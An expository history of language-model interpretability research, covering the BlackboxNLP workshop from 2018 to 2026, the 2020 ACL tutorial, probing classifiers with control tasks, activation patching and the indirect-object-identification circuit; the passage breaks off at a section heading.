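# BlackboxNLP, interpretability tutorials and shared benchmarks: how researchers built common standards for studying language models

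## Two research communities and the venues they share

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its developers can print every number inside it, but they cannot tell from the numbers why it predicted one word rather than another. Interpretability is the study of how to explain such predictions, and two communities pursue it for language models. The *NLP analysis community* grew out of natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. Since the mid-2010s, its members have studied what neural language models represent and how they behave, and they publish mostly at NLP conferences. The *mechanistic interpretability community* tries to reverse-engineer the computations of neural networks, and many of its members first worked at AI laboratories and on online forums.

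The two groups spent several years working on similar questions with similar tools, but read little of each other's work. They have since shared a few venues: the BlackboxNLP workshop, which has run since 2018, a 2020 tutorial at the main NLP conference, a 2025 benchmark with a competition built on it, and a 2026 challenge to reproduce earlier results. It is still partly unclear whether both communities now use the same tasks, measures and terms as a result.

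### Where the two communities came from

The NLP community is the older of the two. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, dates the first studies using probing, the community's best-known method, to 2015, when two groups trained small classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors of numbers that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Researchers then began to study whole networks, including neural translation systems. Unlike older systems, these did not work with explicit phrases and syntax, and by 2016 researchers wanted to know how much syntax they had learned on their own. Interest in the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, grew as it took over one NLP task after another. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of both communities, recount that many of these researchers had struggled to find an audience until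 they got a workshop in 2018 and, in 2020, their own track at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

This community usually explained a model by tying a behaviour or a linguistic property to some part of the network, such as a layer that encodes part of speech or an attention pattern that follows syntax. In their report on the first BlackboxNLP workshop, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019) found four dominant kinds of work, only some of which involved looking inside a model: changing the input and watching performance, decoding knowledge from internal representations, building architectures that are easier to explain, and testing networks on simplified and formal languages.

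Mechanistic interpretability began in computer vision. Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published a series of posts called the Circuits thread between March 2020 and April 2021. Olah coined the term to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an image classifier and which critics had come to distrust. Several of these researchers moved to Anthropic and in 2021 turned to language models. That year they defined their goal as recovering a Transformer's detailed computations, much as a programmer recovers readable source code from a compiled program. To them, explaining a model's behavior meant identifying the mechanism that produced it. Given the text "ABABA", for example, a model can predict "B" because some of its components locate an earlier "A" and others retrieve what followed it.

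Many of the people who joined came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Arguments that language models could threaten human survival had drawn them in. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that until mid-2023 these newcomers shared most of their findings on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. NLP researchers who followed conference proceedings could easily miss these findings.

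The NLP studies and their workshop came before the Circuits thread, so *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) is wrong that an NLP interpretability community arose as a result of the work on vision models. The boundary between the two communities is less clear than the order of events. Their methods overlap so much that Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by the lead authors' backgrounds and networks instead. The overlap also led to a quarrel over the word "mechanistic".

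### One sentence and three methods

English speakers complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, uses this sentence to illustrate a task called indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task, with "a drink" in place of "an apple". Wang and colleagues, who worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that is tiny by present standards. They chose the task because it is real language but a simple rule solves it, which is to output whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause.

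In **a behavioural test**, the researcher feeds the model many such sentences and records how often it prefers the right name, without examining its internal workings. Wang and colleagues used 100,000 examples and compared logits, the raw scores that a model gives each candidate word before it turns them into probabilities. The right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and its average lead was 3.56 logits, which makes a name about 35 times as probable. Mueller and colleagues report 92% for the same model, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives 79.7%. Different scoring rules probably explain part of the spread. Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever "Mary" outranked "John", while Mueller and colleagues let the model write its own continuation, which could begin with "the" or "his". Even with this method, the easiest of the three, readers need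 to know the scoring rule before they can compare results.

**A probing classifier** is a small model trained to predict some property from a network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. In Belinkov's notation, the original model *f* maps an input *x* to an output, *f*ₗ(*x*) stands for the activations at layer *l*, and the probe *g* maps *f*ₗ(*x*) to a property *z*. For the Mary-and-John sentence, *z* could be whether the giver is named first or second in the opening clause. A researcher runs the model on a few thousand sentences of this form, saves the activation vector at the word "to", trains *g* on most of the vectors and checks its accuracy on the rest. Guessing would give 50%. An accuracy near 100% means that the vector contains the information in a form that *g* can extract.

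It does not follow that the model learned to put it there. At the 2018 workshop, as Alishahi and colleagues describe, Zhang and Bowman showed that probes could recover parts of speech quite accurately even from networks with random, untrained weights, apparently because the activations still held the identity of nearby words. One remedy, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, is to train the same probe on randomised labels as well and subtract:

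selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A probe that does well on both the linguistic task and the control task has merely memorised its training data. Selectivity does not address a harder problem, which Belinkov treats as a main limitation of probing. A probe shows a correlation between activations and a property, but the model may never use that property. In work with Ravichander and Hovy, he trained networks on data where a property was useless for the task, and probes could still learn to predict it.

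**Activation patching** tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher replaces the activation with another value and measures the change in the output. Often the replacement comes from a *counterfactual input*, a version of the sentence that differs from the original in one aspect of the task. An example is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", where the right answer is "John" instead of "Mary". The researcher runs the model on this version and stores the activations, then runs it on the original sentence but overwrites one activation, such as a single component's output at the word "to", with the stored value, and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. If the prediction shifts from "Mary" towards "John", that component carries information the model uses to choose the name. If the prediction doesn't shift, either the component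 does not matter here or another component makes up for its loss.

Patching also covers cruder replacements, such as zeros, noise or an average. *Interchange intervention* is the narrower term for patching with a value from a run on another real input. Mueller and colleagues build their benchmark on this version because each component then takes only values it would reach on a real input, although the mixture of activations from two runs may still be one that no real sentence produces. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit two groups, one led by Jesse Vig and one by Atticus Geiger, with first applying the technique to neural networks in 2020. Belinkov was among Vig's co-authors, so this standard tool of mechanistic interpretability comes partly from NLP research.

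The choice of counterfactual matters a great deal. Mueller and colleagues pair every sentence with eight of them, and four, fitted to Mary and John, look like this:

| Changed input | Right answer | What the change isolates |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, *Mary* gave an apple to | John | which of the two is the giver |
| When *John and Mary* went to the store, John gave an apple to | Mary | the order of the names |
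| When Mary and John went to the store, *Bob* gave an apple to | none | the repetition of a name |
| When *Max and Fred* went to the store, *Fred* gave an apple to | Max | the names themselves |

Two researchers can patch the same component using different rows of this table and reach opposite conclusions about it, and both can be right. For example, a component that tracks word order will respond to the second row but perhaps not to the fourth.

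### Circuits and features

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a task. For the Mary-and-John task, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and GPT-2 small has 144 of them. The circuit works in roughly three steps:

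1. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* write into the model's running state that this name has occurred before.
2. At "to", *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) pick up that information and turn the next group of heads away from "John".
3. *Name mover heads*, also at "to", attend to the name that remains, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Four other groups of heads support or oppose these steps. Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output, using a refinement of patching that replaces activations only along chosen paths between components. They then checked what each head does. When they simulated a name mover head attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

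They also set three criteria for the circuit as a whole. It should do the task as well as the full model (*faithfulness*), contain every component the model uses for the task (*completeness*) and contain no irrelevant ones (*minimality*). To test faithfulness, they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations from sentences with three unrelated names, then checked whether the circuit still produced "Mary". The circuit did much better than a naive alternative but failed the most demanding tests. Backup heads complicated the analysis because they copy the name only when the regular name movers are disabled, so removing one part changes what the other parts do. The account also covers only attention heads. The model's other main building blocks, its feed-forward layers, stayed intact in the main experiments, and the model could not do the task at all when Wang and colleagues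 disabled all of these layers except the first.

A *feature* is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to something a person can name. For example, the activation at "to" is a vector of several hundred numbers, and one feature might be the direction in which that vector moves when the repeated name comes second in the opening clause rather than first. Researchers look for directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The nodes of a circuit were features in the original Circuits thread but attention heads in the work of Wang and colleagues, so by 2022 "circuit" already covered objects at two different scales.

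### What each kind of venue does

A *workshop* is a small meeting that runs alongside a large conference. Its organisers have to apply for a place. Under ACL's joint call for 2026, for example, co-chairs assign workshops to that year's conferences. The format suits work that is too new or too specialised for the main programme, and it brings together people who would otherwise publish in different places.

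A *tutorial* is a short course at a conference, and it shapes a field by determining what newcomers learn first. Belinkov, Gehrmann and Pavlick (2020), in *Tutorial Proposal*, justified theirs by arguing that the analysis of neural NLP models still lacked a common framework and methodology. Even the terminology varied. Alishahi and colleagues list four names for what is essentially the probing classifier: auxiliary task, diagnostic classifier, probing and decoding.

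In a *shared task*, organisers publish data and a metric, teams apply their own methods, and each team receives a score on the same scale. NLP researchers have long used this format. In 2019, Belinkov co-organised a shared task on the robustness of machine translation.

A *benchmark* applies the same idea with fixed tasks and metrics but no closing date. Mueller and colleagues describe any benchmark as a claim about what a field should consider important. Theirs also fixes the counterfactual inputs and keeps one test set private so that nobody can tune a method to the answers. Researchers can still get steadily better at a narrow target without learning much else, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge for much-studied tasks like the Mary-and-John one.

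Unlike journals, workshops often let researchers choose whether a paper will be *archival*, meaning that it enters the permanent proceedings and cannot be published again elsewhere, or *non-archival*, which leaves them free to publish it elsewhere. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* for 2026 limits archival papers to eight pages of completed, unpublished work, which goes through double-blind peer review (authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names). Non-archival abstracts run to two pages, skip that review, and may describe unfinished work or a paper that has already appeared at another venue. A mechanistic researcher with a paper at a machine learning conference can therefore still present it to an NLP audience, which helps connect the two communities. Because non-archival work is left out of the proceedings, a count of published papers will miss some of the people who took part.

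### The Israeli groups

Researchers at three Israeli universities appear repeatedly in this history. Yonatan Belinkov took his PhD at MIT and was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard and MIT when he taught the 2020 tutorial. According to the Technion's *Warm congratulations to Dr. Yonatan Belinkov on winning the 2025 Krill Prize* (2025), he joined its computer science faculty in Haifa in October 2020. He is now an associate professor there. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has 23 authors, seven of whom, including Belinkov, gave the Technion as their affiliation. Mor Geva completed her PhD at Tel Aviv University in 2022 and became a senior lecturer there in 2023, according to the university's *Dr. Mor Pipek*, a staff page that lists her under another surname. She co-organised the 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. At Bar-Ilan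 University, Yoav Goldberg co-wrote some of the earliest NLP analysis work, including a 2016 study of whether recurrent networks learn grammatical dependencies and, with Belinkov, a 2017 probing study of sentence embeddings. His former co-author Yanai Elazar, a graduate of the university's NLP lab, has returned to Bar-Ilan as an assistant professor and works on interpretability.

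## The BlackboxNLP workshop, 2018 to 2026

BlackboxNLP is the oldest of these shared venues. Tal Linzen, then at Johns Hopkins University, founded it with Grzegorz Chrupała and Afra Alishahi of Tilburg University. It was first held in Brussels on 1 November 2018, alongside the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), one of the field's main annual meetings. *The 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP* (Linzen, Chrupała and Alishahi, 2018) reports 76 submissions, more than the organisers had expected, and a programme of eight talks and 47 posters. The workshop drew a large audience for researchers who had struggled to get a hearing. Alishahi and colleagues later reported that more than 600 people at EMNLP had signed up, though they put the number of submissions at 75.

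### The first programme

Yoav Goldberg of Bar-Ilan University gave the opening talk, on recurrent neural networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a memory with each word. Much of the work at the first workshop was about these networks. Goldberg's abstract listed three projects: the probing study of sentence embeddings he wrote with Belinkov, a method for extracting a finite-state automaton (a simple machine with a fixed set of states) from a trained network, and a formal comparison of what different kinds of recurrent network can represent.

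The comparison starts from a known theorem that recurrent networks can compute anything a computer can. The proof assumes numbers of infinite precision, which no real machine has, so Goldberg and his co-authors studied networks with finite precision. To recognise strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, a network has to count the a's and check the b's against that count. An LSTM, one popular kind of recurrent network, can do this because its memory values can grow as large as the count requires. A GRU, another popular kind, keeps its memory values between −1 and 1, which limits its ability to count. Alishahi and colleagues call the result striking because engineers saw no great difference between the two in practice.

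The other invited speakers were both from Carnegie Mellon University. Graham Neubig described models whose hidden variables are explicit linguistic structures that a person can read, such as parts of speech or syntax trees. Leila Wehbe spoke about using neural networks to model the brain's response to language, although the brain and the networks are both black boxes.

In one of the four kinds of work that Alishahi and colleagues found in the submissions, researchers changed the input. One such paper removed punctuation from sentences and found that the performance of neural parsers fell more than that of the previous generation of parsers. Another kind decoded knowledge from inside a network. For example, Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez tracked a language model during training and found that it acquired information about parts of speech before information about topics. Mario Giulianelli and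 his co-authors won the best paper award for a probing study that also altered the activations it had probed.

To make a network's computation more transparent, Yiding Hao and colleagues attached an external stack, a last-in, first-out memory, and watched how the network used it. When the network was an LSTM, it made little use of the stack, which showed that an interpretable component does not explain much if the model can do the same work without it. Two groups trained recurrent networks on a formal-language task, matching opening and closing brackets, and both found that the networks handled short strings but did poorly on strings longer than those in training.

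Goldberg's students and colleagues contributed two papers. Shauli Ravfogel, Goldberg and Francis Tyers trained networks to predict verb agreement in Basque and got much lower accuracy than earlier studies had reported for English. Popular architectures may suit English better than other languages, although Alishahi and colleagues note that other differences could explain the gap. Alon Jacovi, Oren Sar Shalom and Goldberg studied convolutional networks, which classify text with many small pattern detectors called filters. They showed that a single filter often responds to several classes of phrase with different meanings, and mechanistic researchers found much the same problem with single neurons.

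### What the founders asked for

Alishahi and colleagues end their report by complaining that researchers in their field had no agreed way to tell whether an analysis method worked. Many authors checked only whether a method's conclusions looked right and matched what they already believed. Some asked human annotators to rate explanations, which is more systematic, but a person may find an explanation reasonable even though the model reached its decision on some other basis. The later idea of faithfulness addresses the same worry.

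They wanted common datasets, more quantitative evaluation and formal "shared or unshared tasks". Some datasets were already circulating, mainly for subject-verb agreement. The workshop had added others, including GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks with a diagnostic test set, which appeared there as an early abstract. In another abstract, Phu Mon Htut, Kyunghyun Cho and Samuel Bowman replicated a study of a network that was supposed to learn grammar on its own, and corrected problems in the original experimental design.

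Progress on shared tasks was slow. *Proceedings of the Third BlackboxNLP Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks* (Alishahi, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) announced a first "shared interpretation mission" but identified only one paper from it, Jaap Jumelet's description of a software library for analysing activations. A competition with common data and a common metric followed only in 2025, seven years after the first workshop.

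### Nine editions

| Year | Host conference and place | Organisers | Papers in the proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | EMNLP, Brussels | Linzen, Chrupała, Alishahi | 33, plus 23 abstracts |
| 2019 | ACL, Florence | Linzen, Chrupała, Belinkov, Hupkes | 28 |
| 2020 | EMNLP, online | Alishahi, Belinkov, Chrupała, Hupkes, Pinter, Sajjad | 32 |
| 2021 | EMNLP, Punta Cana and online | Bastings, Belinkov, Dupoux, Giulianelli, Hupkes, Pinter, Sajjad | 43 |
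| 2022 | EMNLP, Abu Dhabi and online | Bastings, Belinkov, Elazar, Hupkes, Saphra, Wiegreffe | 37 |
| 2023 | EMNLP, Singapore | Belinkov, Hao, Jumelet, Kim, McCarthy, Mohebbi | 29 |
| 2024 | EMNLP, Miami | Belinkov, Chen, Jumelet, Kim, Mohebbi, Mueller | 35 |
| 2025 | EMNLP, Suzhou | Arad, Belinkov, Chen, Kim, Mohebbi, Mueller, Sarti | 32 |
| 2026 | EMNLP, Budapest (late October) | Arad, Belinkov, Chen, Feldhus, Mohebbi, Mueller, Sarti, Tutek | none yet |

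The last column excludes front matter, which the ACL Anthology, the association's online archive, includes in the totals on its *BlackboxNLP* page. Only the 2018 volume printed the extended abstracts.

By this measure the workshop has not grown. The largest volume is from 2021, and the one from 2025 is about as large as the first. Submissions have gone up, though not steadily. In 2023 the workshop received 66 submissions and accepted 29 full papers and 17 non-archival abstracts (Belinkov, Hao and colleagues, 2023). In 2025 it received 99 and accepted 28 full papers, 26 non-archival abstracts and three papers from the competition (BlackboxNLP, 2025). That is an acceptance rate of 58%, compared with 72% in 2018 if one counts the talks and posters on the programme.

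The growth since 2021 is therefore in the abstracts, of which there were only eight that year, possibly because researchers increasingly publish the full paper at a machine learning conference and bring a short version to the workshop. This can't be confirmed from the numbers alone, because an abstract may also describe unfinished work.

### Who stayed

Belinkov has helped organise every edition of the workshop from 2019 to 2026, eight in a row, and nobody else has organised more than four. In 2018, he and Goldberg were among the 45 reviewers. *The BlackboxNLP Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Linzen, Chrupała and colleagues, 2019) lists him as an organiser for the first time. Every later list also includes him, up to the one on the BlackboxNLP (2026) website, and from 2020 on they give his affiliation as the Technion. Linzen last organised the workshop in 2019,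 and Alishahi and Chrupała in 2020.

Two other organisers have worked on the workshop while at Israeli universities. Yuval Pinter was at the Georgia Institute of Technology for the 2020 edition and at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev for the 2021 edition (Bastings, Belinkov and colleagues, 2021, *Proceedings of the Fourth BlackboxNLP Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks*). Dana Arad, a PhD candidate at the Technion, joined in 2025 and is also listed as an organiser for 2026.

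Yanai Elazar is a less clear case. He reviewed for the 2021 edition from Bar-Ilan, but by the time he co-organised the workshop he was a postdoc in Seattle, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, according to the BlackboxNLP (2022) website. Without him, the count is three of the 24 people who have organised the workshop. Belinkov never left, which is the main reason every edition since 2020 has had an organiser at an Israeli university.

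The workshop mostly recruits organisers from its own participants. At least 12 of the 21 organisers who joined after the founding had previously had a paper or abstract there. Giulianelli won the 2018 award and organised the 2021 edition. Martin Tutek presented a paper in Brussels in 2018 and is an organiser for Budapest in 2026. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who wrote the history of the two communities, were organisers in 2022, so they describe the workshop's importance as insiders.

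Reviewers have changed much more than organisers. None of the 53 reviewers listed in the 2025 proceedings was among the 45 from 2018. None of the 24 organisers gave an affiliation with OpenAI, Anthropic or Redwood Research, the organisations behind the early mechanistic studies. Researchers from those organisations have come to BlackboxNLP as speakers and authors, and some organisers, including Belinkov and Aaron Mueller, have taken up mechanistic methods.

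### From recurrent networks to mechanistic interpretability

Paper titles give a rough record of which models people studied. No title in 2018 contains the word BERT, a Transformer model that Google released that autumn. Two titles do in 2019, and eight do in each of 2020 and 2021. In 2025 only one does, while 13 of the 28 full papers have "LLM" or "large language model" in the title.

The invited speakers also changed. In the early years the organisers often invited speakers from linguistics and brain research, as the founders had hoped to attract more neuroscientists. In 2020, Roger Levy of MIT spoke about whether language models process sentences as people do, and Idan Blank of UCLA spoke about what brains and language models can each reveal about the other. The 2022 organisers (Bastings, Belinkov and colleagues, 2022, *Proceedings of the Fifth BlackboxNLP Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting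 Neural Networks*) invited Catherine Olsson of Anthropic, the lead author of a study of induction heads, the components that let a model continue a pattern such as "ABABA". David Bau of Northeastern University also spoke that year, about tracing a stored fact to particular parameters in a language model and then rewriting it.

Olsson's invitation came in 2022, when most mechanistic researchers were still publishing outside conferences. Mechanistic researchers later gave talks on papers they had submitted to the workshop. The schedule on the BlackboxNLP (2023) website lists an oral presentation by Neel Nanda, a prominent mechanistic researcher, with Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg. In 2025 one of the three oral presentations was about a software library for finding circuits, which Michael Hanna had written with co-authors who included researchers at Anthropic. Hanna is an example of how researchers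 had come to move between the two communities, since he had presented a paper on what BERT knows about word categories at the 2021 workshop.

The topics in the call for papers changed in turn. The BlackboxNLP (2019) call listed explaining individual predictions, adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) and applying insights from computer vision to language. The BlackboxNLP (2024) call included "reverse engineering approaches to understanding particular properties of neural models", and a matching phrase in the BlackboxNLP (2023) call suggests that the topic was already there. The 2025 organisers listed it first, as mechanistic interpretability.

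The 2025 list still has separate entries for probing, more interpretable architectures, and simplified or formal languages, which were three of the four kinds of work from 2018. It has no separate entry for the fourth, manipulating the input, and it no longer includes adversarial examples, which were still in the 2024 call. The new entries mostly concern large language models, including how they reason, what they memorise, why they fail and how well researchers can steer them. Steering means changing a model's activations to push its output in a chosen direction.

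The founders' complaint about evaluation evidently remained current, since the organisers have raised the issue in their calls for papers almost throughout the workshop's history. In 2019 they asked how anyone could know that an analysis is valid. In 2025 they asked how we know that an explanation is faithful to the model, and in 2026 the topic was "meta-evaluation" of analysis methods.

The order of the topics is weak evidence of the workshop's focus. The BlackboxNLP call for 2026, with almost the same people in charge, lists mechanistic interpretability tenth of 16. The accepted papers are better evidence. Nine of the 28 full papers from 2025 mention circuits, neurons, steering, mechanisms or sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations as a few active features out of many) in their titles. Others, such as a study of ambiguous plural pronouns and one of Chinese classifiers (words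 that go between a number and a noun), would have fitted the 2018 programme if they had studied a different model. Titles are a crude guide to methods, but they suggest that mechanistic work joined the older linguistic tradition at the workshop without replacing it.

### What the organisers decide

Organisers write the list of topics, invite speakers and recruit reviewers. They and the programme committee choose which accepted papers become talks. Organisers can also add formats, such as the competition in 2025 and the special track on reproducibility in 2026.

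In 2022, authors could not have an archival paper under review at BlackboxNLP and another venue at the same time. The 2026 rules allow this if the other venue does too, but authors must withdraw the paper elsewhere if BlackboxNLP accepts it for the archival track. Researchers whose first choice is a machine learning conference therefore risk less by also submitting to an NLP workshop.

Much of the programme is outside the organisers' control. They depend on what people submit, and since 2021 they have accepted some papers with reviews from ACL Rolling Review, a central service whose reviewers they do not choose. They also give poster space to papers from Findings, a series for work that the main conference judged sound but did not include in its own programme. In 2023 the workshop had 19 Findings papers, compared with 29 full papers of its own.

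The workshop's 2026 call for papers sets no common task, model or metric for ordinary papers. An author can probe or patch any model, choose any counterfactual inputs and report any score, as long as the reviewers find the work convincing. The exception is a shared task. The 2025 competition produced three papers from participating teams, one of which had Arad and Belinkov, both organisers that year, among its authors. The 28 full papers that year came from authors who made these choices themselves. The workshop can therefore bring the two communities together and direct their attention to a standard, but it has little power to make anyone adopt one.

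The ninth workshop will take place in Budapest on 28 or 29 October 2026. Its website went up in the spring without a programme or speakers, and no proceedings had appeared by early October. The BlackboxNLP (2026) announcement on ACL's website listed 8 September for acceptance notices and 20 September for final versions of papers.

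## The 2020 ACL tutorial and the tutorials that followed

By 2020 the NLP analysis community had a workshop and a conference track, but ACL and its sister conferences had never offered a tutorial on the subject. Belinkov gave the first one on 5 July 2020 with Sebastian Gehrmann of Google and Ellie Pavlick of Brown University. ACL met online that year, so *Interpretability and Analysis in Neural NLP* (Belinkov, Gehrmann and Pavlick, 2020) consisted of a recorded talk and two live sessions of three and a half hours each.

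In their proposal, Belinkov and colleagues explained that the field was hard for newcomers to enter because they had to know both recent neural NLP and a set of analysis methods that nobody had standardised. The presenters took most of their material from a 2019 survey by Belinkov and James Glass in an ACL journal.

### Three questions and three families of methods

The framework they offered was a way of sorting methods, plus a questionnaire to fill in for any study. In paraphrase, Belinkov and colleagues asked:

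1. What is the study for? It might serve science, teaching, debugging or the removal of bias, and it might aim to explain a model's structure, its decisions or its data.
2. What will you measure to decide how it came out?
3. Who will use the result, and how much do they know about the model and the subject matter?

They then filled in the answers for the methods they taught:

| Method | Measure of the outcome | What the user has to know |
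|---|---|---|
| Probing classifiers | comparisons of accuracy, for example between layers | the model and the problem domain |
| Challenge sets | relative accuracy on different sets | the linguistic phenomenon, but nothing about the model |
| Interactive display of neurons | hypotheses about the model's behaviour | enough to read the metadata |
| Interactive display of attention | a better understanding of attention | very little |

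The questionnaire helps readers see what kind of evidence a study offers, but it does not make two studies comparable, because each method has its own measure and the presenters did not propose a common dataset or score.

**Structural analysis**, which Belinkov taught, mostly meant probing. His running example was a recurrent translation network. To test for morphology, the researcher trains a probe to predict a tag such as "verb, past, singular, feminine" from the network's state at one word. To test for syntax, the researcher trains a probe to predict the relation between two words, such as subject or object, from the network's states at both. Probes predicted morphology best from the lower layers and syntactic relations best from the higher ones. Both results compare layers with each other, which is safer than interpreting a single accuracy.

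**Behavioural analysis**, Pavlick's part, leaves the model closed and tests it on *challenge sets*, collections of examples that each target one phenomenon. An ordinary test set consists mostly of common constructions, so a model can score well on it and still fail on rare ones. Pavlick distinguished three designs:

- Tightly controlled sets use minimal pairs, such as "The boy by the boats is smiling" against the same sentence with "are". Few other differences can explain the result, but some phenomena do not yield natural pairs.
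- Loosely controlled sets compare averages over examples with and without a property. They can use natural text, at the risk that the two groups also differ in some other way.
- Adversarial sets concentrate on a model's known weaknesses, and they go out of date quickly as models change.

When a model fails a challenge set, the model may be flawed or its training data may have lacked the construction being tested. One way to tell is to train the model briefly on a few challenge examples and test it again. If it then does well, the training data were probably the cause. Even when a model passes, the result does not show how it solved the task. Pavlick's slides call minimal pairs "counterfactuals", and activation patching uses counterfactual inputs based on the same principle.

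Gehrmann's part covered **interaction and visualisation**, which come before testing in the research process. In his example, a researcher marks a noun phrase, and a tool lists the neurons whose activation stays above a chosen threshold throughout the phrase. If the same neurons respond to other noun phrases, the researcher has a hypothesis to test by probing or with a challenge set. Gehrmann warned that a visualisation can rarely confirm a hypothesis by itself, and that a tool built for one task is almost never useful for another. He also took participants through the code for a simple attention visualisation. The tutorial's shorter final part covered adversarial examples, models that generate explanations of their own output, and formal languages.

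### When the probe learns the task itself

The main methodological warning was that a probe's high accuracy may not be evidence about the model, because the probe is also a trained classifier and may have learned the property from its own training labels. Belinkov and colleagues suggested comparing the probe's accuracy with a baseline, such as a probe on random features, and with a *skyline*, the score of the best system built for that task. They also taught the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

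For part-of-speech tagging, the control works like this:

1. Give every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Boy" might become a preposition and "smiling" a determiner.
2. Relabel the whole corpus accordingly, so that "boy" is a preposition every time it occurs.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations, with these labels in place of the real ones.
4. Subtract the control accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags, which gives the probe's selectivity.

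The random tags don't depend on grammar, so the probe has to memorise which tag goes with each word. In an invented example, a linear probe scores 97% on the real tags and 72% on the random ones, while a probe with a hidden layer scores 97% and 92%. Their selectivities are 25 and 5 points. The second probe could have reached most of its score by memorising each word's tag, so its 97% is weak evidence that the activations encode parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang found that, in practice, linear probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers at similar accuracy.

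How large a gap counts as evidence? Belinkov and colleagues asked for high accuracy on the linguistic task and low accuracy on the control but gave no threshold, and a universal one would not make much sense. The difficulty of the control depends on the data. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, pointed out that a lookup table can solve it without any learned parameters. The table returns the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words, so its accuracy is

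1 − (share of test words not seen in training) × (share of test tags that differ from the most common one)

If 5% of the test words are new and the most common tag covers 15% of the test tags, the table scores 1 − 0.05 × 0.85, or about 96%. With 20% new words, it scores 83%. A gap of ten points therefore means different things on different corpora. Pimentel and colleagues also objected that the control removes ambiguity. In English, "walk" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag.

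A second problem is that the control accuracy partly depends on the model. Hewitt and Liang designed the task so that only the probe could learn it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this assumption by running the same control on a model with random weights, and control accuracy fell substantially for all three of its probing methods. The trained activations had evidently made the random tags easier to learn, perhaps by identifying each word more clearly. Low selectivity may therefore reflect the activations rather than an overly powerful probe.

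Hewitt and Liang found that two layers of ELMo, a recurrent language model, had almost the same tagging accuracy but very different selectivity. The less selective layer may encode less grammar, or it may encode word identity more clearly.

Selectivity works best for comparing probes on the same corpus, with the same tags and the same random assignment. If two probes are equally accurate, the one with the larger gap gives better evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, explains that a small gap leaves researchers unable to tell what the probe has relied on. Such a gap does not prove that the property is absent from the activations.

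### Two further limits

Pimentel and colleagues had a more basic disagreement with the usual advice to keep probes simple. In the notation of the tutorial, *h* is the activation that the model computes from the input *x*, and *z* is the property. The information that *h* carries about *z* is

*I*(*h*; *z*) = *H*(*z*) − *H*(*z* | *h*)

where *H*(*z*) is the uncertainty about the property and *H*(*z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once *h* is known. A weak probe overestimates the second term, so Pimentel and colleagues recommended the most powerful probe available. They also showed that, under mild assumptions, *I*(*h*; *z*) = *I*(*x*; *z*). The model computes *h* from *x* and cannot add information about the sentence, and if it loses none, the activations contain exactly as much about parts of speech as the raw text does.

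Probing then cannot measure how much grammatical information a model has acquired. Belinkov and colleagues replied that it can still measure how easily a probe extracts the information, which differs between layers and between models. They pointed to a method by Voita and Titov that counts the bits needed to transmit both the probe and the labels given the activations. A probe that memorises can be accurate, but it needs more bits. In their example, a probe on the lowest layer reached 96.3% accuracy on a control task but needed a long code.

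The other limit is that even a highly selective probe cannot show whether the model uses the property. In July 2020, Belinkov suggested addressing this by intervening in the activations. His three examples included work by Giulianelli and colleagues, who won the 2018 BlackboxNLP award. They trained a probe to read grammatical number from a network's states, then adjusted the states to make the probe more accurate. The network's general language modelling hardly changed, but its performance on a verb-agreement test changed a lot. Another example, a 2019 study that Belinkov co-wrote, shifted neurons in a translation network towards their average value for a given property. This turned past tense into present in 67% of cases but changed gender or number in only 20–30%.

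His third example was the 2020 study he co-wrote with Vig and others, which was an early use of activation patching. The study compared the probability of "she" after "the nurse said that" with its probability after "the man said that", and measured how much of the difference passed through particular neurons and attention heads. The NLP tutorial thus presented a central technique of mechanistic interpretability as a way to address the limits of probing, more than a year before Anthropic's researchers published their account of Transformer circuits.

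### Other ways to divide the field

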